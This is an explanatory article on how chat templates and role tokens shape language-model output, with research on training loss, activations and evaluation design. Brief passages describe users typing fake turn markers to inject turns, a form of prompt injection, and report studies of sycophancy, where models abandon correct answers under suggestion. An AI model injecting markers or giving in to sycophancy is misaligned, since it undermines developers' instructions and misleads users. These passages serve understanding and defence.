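# How chat templates and role tokens change what a language model writes

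## What does the model receive when a chat template is used?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and estimates what comes next. In chat products such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, the user sees a dialogue, but the model receives one long sequence and continues it. The chat template is a rule, usually a small program that ships with the model, for turning the list of messages into that sequence. It writes them as a single string, with markers for where each message begins and ends and whose message it is. Omitting the markers or using another model's can make the same model write something quite different.

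The model receives a sequence of tokens. A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, cuts text into words, parts of words, spaces and punctuation marks, and replaces each piece with a number. In an example from OpenAI's guide to its gpt-oss models, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes the eight tokens 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The number 17 stands for the digit 2, and 13 for the full stop.

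From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. Software around the model picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A chat template only adds tokens to the context on which the next token's probability depends. It does not change the model's weights.

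Training sets those weights in two broad phases. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first, which converts a large multilingual collection of text into tokens and trains the model to predict each next token. This produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The result is a chat model, which papers also call an instruct, instruction-tuned or aligned model. Instruction fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on conversations already formatted with the chat template. The objective excludes the user's words, so the model learns to predict replies rather than questions.

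### One question in four formats

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" The simplest way to put it to a model is plain completion, which means passing in the raw text and letting the model continue. For the Llama 3 base model, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows one token that marks the beginning of the text, followed directly by whatever the user wrote. Base models have no prompt format beyond that, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* explains. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains the most common software for running them.)

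A chat model normally receives the question as a message labeled with a role, which shows whose message it is. The usual roles are system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for results from outside programs. Role tokens mark where a role's turn begins or ends. Most formats build them around special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for markup. Ordinary typed text does not normally produce these special tokens.

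The table shows the question in four formats. Each column, read from the top down to the generation prompt, gives the model's input in order. ChatML is OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, from 2023, and *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) preserves a copy of OpenAI's description. The Mistral column follows *Control Tokens*, Mistral AI's explanation of its own format.

| Part | Plain completion | ChatML | Llama 3 | Mistral |
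|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of text | One special token | One special token, if the model has one | One special token | One special token |
| Opening of the user's turn | Nothing | A message-opening token, the word "user", a line break | A header-opening token, the word "user", a header-closing token, a blank line | An instruction-opening token, then a space in some versions |
| Content | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
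| End of the user's turn | Nothing | A message-ending token, a line break | An end-of-turn token | An instruction-closing token |
| Generation prompt | Nothing | A message-opening token, the word "assistant", a line break | A header-opening token, the word "assistant", a header-closing token | Nothing further |
| What the model writes to end its reply | An end-of-text token, if it comes | The message-ending token | The end-of-turn token | The end-of-sequence token |

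The generation prompt is the opening marker of the assistant's turn, placed at the end of the input so that the model writes as the assistant. In ChatML and Llama 3, it differs from the opening of the user's turn only in the role name. The Mistral format has no role names. It encloses the user's message in a pair of tokens, and everything between the closing token and the end of the sequence belongs to the assistant, so the closing token also serves as the generation prompt.

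The amount of markup also differs. Llama 3 uses six special tokens for this question, and Mistral uses three. Spacing is part of the format too. Meta notes that line breaks belong to the prompt, and Mistral AI's template versions differ in whether a space follows the opening marker. In ChatML and Llama 3, if the developer supplies a system message, it comes before the user's turn in the same kind of wrapper, labeled "system".

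### How the template writes the string

Developers seldom type any of this. They supply a list in which each item has two fields, role and content, and the template program does the rest. Most open-weight models carry a template in Jinja, a small language that web developers use for filling in pages. Lambert gives an annotated one for ChatML:

1. Check whether the list begins with a system message.
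2. Write the beginning-of-text token.
3. Go through the messages in turn. If user and assistant messages fail to alternate, halt with an error.
4. For each message, write the opening token, the role's name, a line break, the content without stray spaces at either end, the ending token and another line break.
5. If the caller has asked for a generation prompt, write the opening of an assistant message and leave it empty.

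The tokenizer then converts the string to numbers. When the user sends another message, the software adds the model's reply and the new message to the list and renders the whole list again.

The last step, which opens the model's reply, is optional because developers use the same template for two purposes. When they prepare training data, the conversation already contains the replies, so they don't need to open a new one. When they want a new reply, they turn the option on. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Chat templates*, warns that without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

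A developer can also write the start of the assistant's turn, called a prefill, for the model to continue. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the prefill is an opening brace and the field "name". The template leaves off the ending token, so the model continues the reply from there. OpenAI's 2023 description of ChatML ruled out completing partial messages this way.

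Templates may add text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, so the message list may not show the model's full input. In an example from *Chat Templates*, a lesson in Hugging Face's course on small models, the developer's system message is one sentence about having access to tools. The template for SmolLM3, Hugging Face's own small model, expands that sentence into a page with a knowledge cutoff, the day's date, a reasoning mode, and the full definitions of two functions with instructions for calling them.

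### Why typing the marker is not the same

A special token prints as a short string, usually a name between angle brackets and vertical bars, but the model receives only the token's number. In gpt-oss, the token that begins a message is number 200006. If a user types the same characters and the tokenizer treats them as ordinary text, it splits them into several ordinary tokens for brackets, bars and letters. These have different numbers, and the model has learned different things about them.

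Mistral AI's first format lacked this separation. Its markers were plain text, each a word in square brackets, and the tokenizer could split each one into three tokens. According to Mistral AI's *Tokenization*, the first Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B chat models used this version. It wasted tokens and let a user type a marker inside a message, so that one turn appeared to end and another to begin. Later versions gave each marker its own number, added during fine-tuning, which typed text was not supposed to produce.

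This protection depends on the software. OpenAI's description gives ChatML in two forms. One is a list that keeps special tokens separate from text. The other is a single string, which OpenAI labelled "unsafe" because a program that looks for markers in the string cannot distinguish the template's markers from those typed by the user. OpenAI compared the risk to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form.

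The wrapper can combine special tokens with ordinary text. In ChatML and Llama 3, for example, the word "user" is ordinary text next to a special token. A developer using ChatML can therefore write a new role without changing the vocabulary.

### How a reply ends

An answer ends when the software running the model samples the end-of-turn token and stops generating. This token is part of the model's vocabulary, and the model gives it a probability at every step, as it does every other token. If the software ignored it, the model would keep producing tokens.

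The model has to learn where to put the stop token. Lambert's teaching code trains the base version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on human-written instructions and prints sample outputs every 50 steps. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and ends them with that token.

Base models also have an ending token, but it marks the end of a document. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 4 states that only the pretrained models generate the end-of-text token, while an end-of-turn token marks the end of a chat reply.

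### What comes back

Given the plain question about France, a base model may well continue with more questions, as in Lambert's example, where it goes on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is sensible because such questions often come from a quiz or worksheet. A chat model answers that the capital of France is Paris.

Lambert also prints real outputs for an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models gave the correct name, but they treated the prompt as different kinds of text and ended their outputs at different points.

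Comparing a base model with a chat model, each in the format used in its training (plain text for the base model, its own template for the chat model), changes both the weights and the input format. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in output comes from training and how much from the template. To separate the two effects, researchers have to run both the base weights and the chat weights with and without the template.

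### From written dialogues to message formats

The chat wrapper is older than special role tokens. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) got assistant-like behaviour from models with up to 52 billion parameters by putting a 4,600-word text containing 14 invented conversations in front of the user's question. jareddk published it in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The text opens by introducing dialogues between various people and an AI assistant, describes the assistant as polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and then begins a conversation about whether to salt the water for spaghetti. The labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" mark the speakers.

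These labels were ordinary text, and so was the stop signal. The software ended a reply when the model wrote "Human:", the start of the next speaker's line. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop signal. Even cutting the 14 conversations to one seemed to make the results worse. The long text also supplied a persona, the character whose words the model produces, shown in its voice, claims and habits.

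The same paper moved the effect of the prompt into the weights. In what Askell and colleagues called context distillation, they trained a model to give, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original model gave with it. With C for the prompt, X for other text, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the new one, the training minimised

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where D_KL measures how far the second set of probabilities lies from the first. It worked about as well as the prompt on many of their tests, though people comparing the two still chose the prompted model about 53% of the time. So by 2021 researchers could already put much the same behaviour in front of the question or inside the model.

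OpenAI gave the wrapper its own tokens in March 2023, when it opened the ChatGPT models to developers. Earlier GPT models took unstructured text, but these took a list of messages. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, noted that the model still received the input as a sequence of tokens, in the new ChatML format. Each message had contents and a header, which at the time held only the speaker's role. OpenAI hoped that marking the source of each piece of text would help the model tell a developer's instructions from a user's, and eventually solve the problem of prompt injection.

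The company kept up the public description for only about five months, according to *Chat Templates* by Asimov's Addendum. By then other developers had adopted ChatML, and it became the usual starting point for open-weight models, though never a universal one. Two chat models trained from the same base can use different templates. Mistral AI's own chat version of Mistral 7B uses the bracketed instruction markers, while Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained from the same weights, labels its turns with role names.

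At first, users had to find the right format in a model's documentation, if it was there, and write the code themselves. In October 2023, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) announced that the template would be stored with the tokenizer, which is downloaded with the model. The main reason was that a wrong format makes answers worse without producing an error message. Hugging Face recommended ChatML for new models but thought it was too late to impose a standard, since several important models had already been trained on other formats.

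The formats have since grown to cover more than conversation. By 2024 an assistant message could have a recipient, such as a Python interpreter, and OpenAI (2024) showed such a message rendered with special tokens for the recipient, the content and the end of the turn. OpenAI's harmony format, released with gpt-oss in 2025, adds a developer role to the usual four and sorts the assistant's output into channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls and "final" for the answer the user reads.

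Much of a modern reply can be reasoning and markup, as in OpenAI's example of the question "What is 2 + 2?" The model outputs 36 tokens: eight for the answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", 18 for a short note of reasoning, and ten for markup, including the names of the role and the channels.

Tool calls are formatted the same way. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes an assistant message with a weather function as its recipient and the city as its content, and ends it with a special token reserved for calls. The software stops generating, runs the function, adds the result as a tool message and opens a new assistant turn. Once the model has given a final answer, OpenAI advises dropping the earlier reasoning from the history and replacing the token that ended the reply with the ordinary end-of-message token, so the next input contains an edited version of what the model wrote.

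Open-weight developers have mostly extended ChatML instead of replacing it. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows Alibaba's Qwen3 using ChatML's message markers and adding an empty pair of reasoning tags after the assistant's opening, in effect an instruction to skip reasoning. Newer templates are sizable programs. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community replacement for the official templates of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, has reached version 22.3. Its features include a scan for tags that set the reasoning effort, an XML format for tool calls and the shortening of oversized inputs.

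The chat templates of the leading closed models are harder to inspect. OpenAI says its harmony format mimics its developer interface, and Asimov's Addendum judges harmony very similar to the format OpenAI's closed models use. But Asimov's Addendum also reported, when harmony came out, that Anthropic and other leading developers did not disclose their formats. Experiments that remove or replace the template therefore rely mostly on open-weight models.

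## Why can a few marker tokens change what the model writes next?

Training conversations are formatted with the chat template before the model sees them, so the markers are in its input while it learns almost everything that post-training teaches it about writing replies.

### What the training loss contains

A loss is the number that training reduces by adjusting the weights. For instruction fine-tuning, let x₁, …, xₙ be the tokens of one rendered conversation, markers included. Let mₜ be 1 if token t belongs to an assistant reply and 0 if it doesn't. With θ for the weights, the loss on that conversation is

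L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the loss in this form and uses the markers to set m, so that only tokens after an assistant marker and before the next user marker count toward the loss. These include the token that ends the reply, so the model learns to stop as part of learning to answer.

In the earlier example, the user asks about the capital of France and the reply is "The capital of France is Paris." The first term in the sum is the log probability of "The", given the beginning-of-text token, the user's header, the question, the end-of-turn token and the assistant's header. The second term is the log probability of "capital", given those same tokens plus "The". Every term in the sum is conditioned on the markers as well as the question.

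Each training step therefore adjusts the weights to make the assistant's words more probable after a templated prefix. The model uses the same weights to predict what follows plain text, so those predictions change too, but the loss neither encourages nor penalises that change. How a chat model responds to the bare question depends on generalisation, meaning how far what it learned on one kind of input carries over to another.

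The same is true in the later stages of post-training. Lambert notes that they all rely on the chat template and leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss. In a conversation with several turns, developers may compute the loss on every assistant reply or only the last one. Either way, the earlier turns and their markers stay in the prefix.

Leaving the user's words out of the training loss is only a convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes them and omits only the template's own tokens, which never vary. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, weighted prompt and response tokens separately. They trained 525 models, covering 35 pairs of weights on five base models and three datasets. The conventional pair, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, never had the best average over five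 benchmarks. The best pairs beat it by a relative 6.55% on average, although choosing the best of 35 on the same benchmarks inflates that figure.

If developers score the user's words, the sum gains terms, but in templated data those terms also have markers in their prefixes, so the argument about plain text still holds. Chatterjee and colleagues also found a case of generalisation. In many of their runs, a model trained on prompts alone, with no weight on any response, followed instructions better than the base model.

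### A marker as evidence

The loss explains why the markers matter after training. A second way of looking at it explains why so few tokens are enough. A base model has learned from quizzes, forums, manuals, novels and much else, and its next-token prediction behaves roughly like an average over the sources that the text so far could have come from:

p(next | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) · p(next | text, s)

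Here s is a kind of source, such as a worksheet or a dialogue with an assistant. The model doesn't store a list of these sources, but the formula describes fairly well how context changes its output.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5% of the plausible sources for the question about France are assistant dialogues, and that a certain marker is 1,000 times likelier to appear in those dialogues than elsewhere. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

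(0.05 / 0.95) × 1,000 ≈ 52.6

Odds of 52.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 98%. Suppose also that a direct answer comes next 90% of the time in an assistant dialogue and 10% of the time in other sources. The marker then raises the chance of a direct answer from 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) to about 88.5%.

The marker's length doesn't affect the calculation. The question is longer than the marker, but it is about as common in quizzes as in chats, so it hardly changes the odds. A marker only ten times likelier in assistant dialogues than elsewhere would raise the 5% to about 34%.

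This explanation assumes that the base model can already produce suitable answers but gives them too low a probability. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found evidence for this by testing whether a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. Instruction tuning did not improve the models' results on this test. The Llama 2 7B base model favored the right response 80.4% of the time, and the same model after instruction tuning did so 77.4% of the time. For an early OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after.

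Hewitt and colleagues then got a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights. They multiplied its next-token probabilities by those from three handwritten rules:

- Raise the probability of ending the reply as it grows longer.
- Shift the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts (for example, make "I" and the angle bracket from the markers much less likely).
- Penalise words that the reply has already used.

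An AI judge compared the results with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The plain base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the base model with rules won 24.4%. That is still far from equal, and several of the sample answers are poor. But if three crude rules can raise the win rate that much, the change a marker has to make in the probabilities can't be very complicated.

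### Where the Bayesian picture fails

Many markers never occurred in pretraining because a developer added them as special tokens during fine-tuning, as Mistral AI did. The base model has no learned association between these tokens and the text that follows them, so fine-tuning has to create one. It can do this with almost any label. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the role names in their template with the letters A and B, and one of their training methods, described below, scored 41.8% against full instruction tuning, compared with 43.3% using the real names. The words "user" and "assistant" made little difference once training had taught the model what follows each tag.

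The other failure matters more for comparing models. In the example, removing the marker returns the model to its original 5%, but removing the markers from a chat model's input doesn't restore its behavior from before post-training, because post-training also changed the weights that process plain text.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its activations even on unrelated text. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for a token. They ran 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice, and their original versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text from the kind of corpus used in pretraining. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference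 between the two models' activations. When they translated this average back into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words concerned the fine-tuning subject. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text much like its fine-tuning data.

Removing the difference from three small fine-tuned models made them worse at predicting their training data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training set was a simpler remedy. One ordinary sample for every ten narrow ones shrank the traces considerably, as one would expect once the loss includes terms for plain prefixes.

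These fine-tunes were deliberately narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also reports that the method detects few or no traces of broad training, such as chat training. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can change how a model processes plain text, but they don't estimate how much chat training does so.

### Taking the format apart

If markers work because of the text that came before and after them in training, then changing the format during training should show which parts of it are necessary. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test, although its main subject is tokenizers. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary allows others, so "cat" can be one token or three single-letter tokens. The researchers gave models text split into single characters, a format that was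 not used in the models' training.

Chat models kept most of their normal performance over 20 benchmarks, with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct keeping 90.8%, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B Instruct 62.0%. Base models wrote garbled text. One, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear". The base models had received the instruction between the words "Question:" and "Answer:", so a format they had not been trained on was not enough to prevent the errors. Most of the robustness appeared during instruction fine-tuning.

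To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 1B base model several times on instructions and responses, changing one thing in each run. They tested every version on input split into characters. Their spelling score is the share of output words that are among the 10,000 most common in English. Their grammaticality score is 1 minus the number of errors per word, or 0 if fewer than half the output words are spelled correctly.

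| Change | What the model trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Instruction in the user's turn, response in the assistant's, loss on the response | Robust, spelling 0.786 |
| Full loss | The same text, with the instruction scored too | Still robust |
| Simpler template | "Question:" and "Answer:" instead of the chat markers | Still robust |
| No template | Instruction and response run together | Not robust, spelling 0.0698 |
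| No instruction | The start of a response in the user's turn, the rest in the assistant's | Not robust, spelling 0.181, grammaticality 0.158 |

The run with the full loss rules out masking as the cause. The two failures show that the model needed both a recognisable boundary and a change of speaker at that boundary. Without a template, the model still trained on questions followed by answers, but nothing marked where each answer began. The training data without instructions had all the usual markers, but the text continued across them with no change of speaker.

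The boundary probably doesn't need to be a special token, although Zheng and colleagues sometimes describe it as one. In their own run with "Question:" and "Answer:", these ordinary words worked as well once the model had trained on them.

Their explanation is that models process a word split into characters as if someone had misspelled it. Two small tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. When asked to repeat such words while correcting any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat model 92.0%, so both recognised the words. When given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled but oddly split one, and asked which was misspelled, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to guessing. A base model continues the text in the style it finds, including apparent mistakes, whereas a chat model has learned that the text after the boundary is fluent however the user spells.

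This account also explains the run without instructions, in which the assistant's turn always continued the same document. That would lead the model to keep the style of the preceding text.

However, the experiment is narrow. It tested one model with a billion parameters, on one dataset, for one unusual kind of robustness. The run without a template also changed two things at once, since the markers were missing from both the training data and the test instruction. It doesn't show what happens when a model is trained with a template and is then prompted without it, which is the usual situation when somebody formats a prompt wrongly.

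One result from Hewitt and colleagues seems at first to contradict the failure without instructions. They trained models on responses alone, keeping the template but leaving the user's turn empty, so the models never saw which question a response belonged to. With 1,030 examples, this was enough for Llama 2 7B to win 43.3% of comparisons against the fully instruction-tuned version, and OLMo 7B did about as well, at 43.7%. (This is the method that scored 41.8% with the letters A and B.)

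A complete response always began at the assistant's marker in Hewitt and colleagues' data, but the marker fell in the middle of a response in Zheng and colleagues' data, so the models learned to write different things after it. The tests also differed, since Hewitt and colleagues used normally tokenized questions. Even so, the likeliest explanation for both results is that training doesn't need to include questions if it teaches the model that a reply starts at the marker, because the base model can already match a reply to a question.

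The training doesn't have to cover many subjects either. Llama 2 7B trained only on grade-school maths problems won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests with the instruction-tuned model. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves and won 2.1%, no better than the base model.

### Features at the template tokens

Training that ties replies to markers ought to leave signs inside the network at the positions of those markers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for differences between the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of two models into one shared set of features. For a text x,

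h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,base + b_base
h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,chat + b_chat

where h is the activation at one layer, fⱼ is how strongly feature j is active, and b is a constant. The strength is common to both models, but each has its own direction d for the feature. If a feature's direction in the base model has a length close to zero, the base model makes no use of it, and the feature counts as chat-only.

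Earlier crosscoders found too many chat-only features, because their training penalised long directions and could shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model even when the feature was present there. Minder and colleagues used a version that keeps only the most active features, and most of the chat-only features it found passed their checks. Many are easy to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user, and several respond to different grounds for refusing a request. Another is strongly active when a user asks Gemma "When were you scared?" and much less active for "When are people scared?"

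About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. This correlation could arise even if those features didn't influence the reply, because the base model had little opportunity to learn about template tokens, so features for them would tend to look chat-only anyway.

In the same paper, Minder and colleagues therefore intervened on the chat model as it processed 512 chat exchanges. They also ran the base model on these exchanges. At the chat model's middle layer, they replaced its activations with the base model's at every position except the template tokens, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They used the KL divergence (the D_KL of the context distillation formula) to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the untouched chat model. Zero would mean that the base model's activations made no difference.

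The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the second through tenth tokens. A comparison test used base activations at every position and added back the more chat-specific half of a large set of chat features. Over the same nine tokens, this removed 50% of the divergence that base activations caused on their own. Keeping the chat activations at the template tokens did as well or slightly better. So a few positions carried about half of the measured difference at the beginning of a reply, where the two models differ most.

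This is much stronger evidence than the 40%, because it shows that what the chat model computes at the template tokens affects what it writes. A token's activation depends on everything before it, so the activations at the template tokens after the question can summarize the question and how to treat it. The information therefore doesn't all have to come from the markers themselves. Minder and colleagues cite concurrent work by Leong and colleagues, who found that refusals rely on information gathered at the template tokens in this way.

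A noticeable part of the difference remained unexplained, and the experiment covers one layer of one small model. The method also can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older feature that training caused to respond to new inputs. Because the later layers had the chat model's weights throughout, the result doesn't show what the same markers would do in a base model.

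## How can the template's effect be separated from the effect of training?

Testing the base weights and the chat weights, each with and without the template, gives four scores. The usual comparison includes only two of them because it tests each model in the format used in its training. The weights and the format therefore change together.

### The two-by-two comparison

Let Y(w, f) be the score of weights w on input format f. A weight effect is the change in score when the weights change and the format doesn't. A template effect is the change when the format changes and the weights don't. There are two of each:

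W_plain = Y(chat, plain) − Y(base, plain)
W_templated = Y(chat, templated) − Y(base, templated)
T_base = Y(base, templated) − Y(base, plain)
T_chat = Y(chat, templated) − Y(chat, plain)

The interaction is the amount by which the template effect differs between the two sets of weights:

I = T_chat − T_base = W_templated − W_plain

Take these invented scores, in percent:

| | Plain text | Template |
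|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 40 | 35 |
| Chat weights | 50 | 70 |

The native gap is 70 − 40 = 30 points. Changing the weights first and then adding the template splits it into 10 + 20, so the template seems to add 20 points. Adding the template first splits it into −5 + 35, so the template seems to subtract 5 points. Both splits are correct, but they differ because 25 points come from the interaction between the chat weights and the template. The template's share would have a single value only if that interaction were zero.

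Averaging the two routes gives 22.5 points for the weights and 7.5 for the template. These add up to 30, but 7.5 describes neither model, since the template lowers one model's score by 5 and raises the other's by 20. Choosing the effect that fits the question is more useful. A developer who wants to know how far the score would fall if they forgot the template needs T_chat, which is 20. Someone asking how post-training changed the model's handling of ordinary text needs W_plain, which is 10.

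Interactions should be common, since post-training ties replies to markers that a base model may never have seen. But their size depends on the scale used to measure them. If the template doubles the odds of a correct answer for both models, a base model at 10% rises to about 18% and a chat model at 50% rises to about 67%. The interaction is 8.5 percentage points, but it is zero when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

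The interaction is also noisier than the other effects because it combines four scores. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the four errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice that, so an interaction of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. Asking the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the noise.

### The comparison on real models

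In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) obtained all four scores for several model families. They studied sycophancy, here a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when someone suggests a wrong one. Both formats used the same multiple-choice question, the same instruction to answer with one letter, and the word "Answer:" just before the point of measurement. In the chat format, the researchers prefilled that word in the assistant's turn and supplied no system message.

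Adding the template to the base models, or removing it from the chat models, neither created nor removed the effect of a suggestion in the prompt. It sometimes changed how firmly models held their answers, which Yao and colleagues measured as the lead of the model's own answer over another option, in log-odds (one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7). The Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 chat models were about as firm on plain text as in the template, so their extra firmness over the base models comes from the weights. In Mistral 7B, however, the template changed the base model's lead by less than half a unit but raised the chat model's from roughly 5–8 units to 14–16, so the template's effect depended strongly on training.

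The template combines special tokens, role names and a dialogue layout, and a third format can help separate their effects. For the OLMo 2 base model, Yao and colleagues added a format with the plain-text labels "User:" and "Assistant:". Without labels, the user's own suggestion moved the model more than a professor's did, but adding the labels reversed that order. So casting the model as an assistant can change a result even without special tokens.

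Many studies lack one of the four scores. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and chat models about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". The rate was 12% for base models on plain text, 36% for chat models on plain text and 53% for chat models in the template. Changing the weights first and then adding the template splits the 41-point gap into 24 points for the weights and 17 for the template. Checking the opposite order requires the base models' rate in the template, which is missing. If that rate were 30%, for example, the split would be 18 points for the template and 23 for the weights.

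Sometimes it is hard to get a meaningful score for a base model on prompts in the chat format. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B wrote gibberish when given such prompts. The researchers used raw prompts for it instead and acknowledged that their comparison with the chat model mixed the effects of post-training and the template. A score for the gibberish would have reflected the model's trouble with the template's markers more than its ability at the task.

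Another solution is to give both models plain text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) put the same six worked examples before each test item for base and chat models. The base models then gave at least 99% of their next-token probability to "YES" or "NO", so every answer was readable. Most of the chat models were also tested in their own templates, which gives three of the four scores.

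*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports results for base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, both on plain text and in the chat template. In both formats, the chat model agreed with a reference ranking better than the base model did at every size. But the template greatly increased the margins of the 3B and 7B chat models, so the size of the lead depended on the format.

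The conditions can differ in wording as well as in weights and template. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the base model had no user turn, so the researchers gave it the wrong answer as a bare statement of fact. They then added a chat condition with the same phrasing, which removed the difference in wording, but the weights and the template still changed together.

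### The "LLM DNA" ablation

An ablation removes one part of a method to see whether the result changes. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the chat template from a method for tracing which models descend from which. The method gives each model 600 prompts, converts each response into numbers that represent its meaning, and compresses the result into a short vector, the model's "DNA". A classifier then uses two models' vectors to predict whether the models are related. The test data came from 83 pairs with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs.

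Wu and colleagues tested chat models on the same prompts with and without the template, and always gave base models plain text. Removing the template raised accuracy with all three programs they used to convert responses into numbers, from 91.9% to 93.0%, from 93.2% to 95.8%, and from 93.4% to 94.5%. They concluded that using plain text for both chat and base models makes the comparison between them fairer.

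A gain in this direction is plausible, because a template on only one side of the comparison adds a difference unrelated to ancestry. But a gain of 1 to 3 points is weak evidence. Accuracy varied by about 5 points across random seeds, and each test set held only about 33 pairs, so a single pair changes accuracy by about 3 points. The three results also come from the same collection of models, so they are not independent. Plain text is the fairer choice only for some questions. A researcher studying how a chat model behaves for its users has to keep the template.

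### Settings that can look like a template effect

Evaluation software can change other things when it adds the template. The lm-evaluation-harness, a common program for running benchmarks, has an option to apply a model's template to every question, and its documentation shows that many other settings matter too.

The most basic choice in comparing a model with and without its template is how to score an answer. For multiple-choice tasks, lm-evaluation-harness can compare the log-probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For generation tasks, the model writes until it reaches a stop sequence, and a filter may then extract the answer. A base model that gives the right option the highest probability can still fail a generation task if it continues with another quiz question or phrases its answer in a way the filter misses. If a researcher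 uses log-probabilities for plain text and generated answers for the template, the difference between the scoring methods will look like an effect of the template. *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, lists the output type and the filter among the things to check when scores are unexpected.

Log-probabilities can mislead too, because ranking only the letters A to D always produces a top-ranked letter, even if the model would have written something else. Yao and colleagues checked this by letting each model write a continuation. The written letter matched the top-ranked one at least 98.5% of the time, except for the Mistral base model and, on one dataset, the Qwen2.5 base model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Mistral base model gave no readable letter in 4.9% of plain-text cases and 9.9% of templated ones.

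Generated answers also need a length limit, which was 500 tokens in Maczan's experiment. A chat model in its template may start with an introduction or some reasoning and reach the limit before it answers. On plain text, the same model may answer at once and then keep writing. If the filter takes the first answer, the limit would lower only the templated score. A length limit did distort the results of one study of retrieval. Counting how many answers reach the limit in each condition would reveal the problem.

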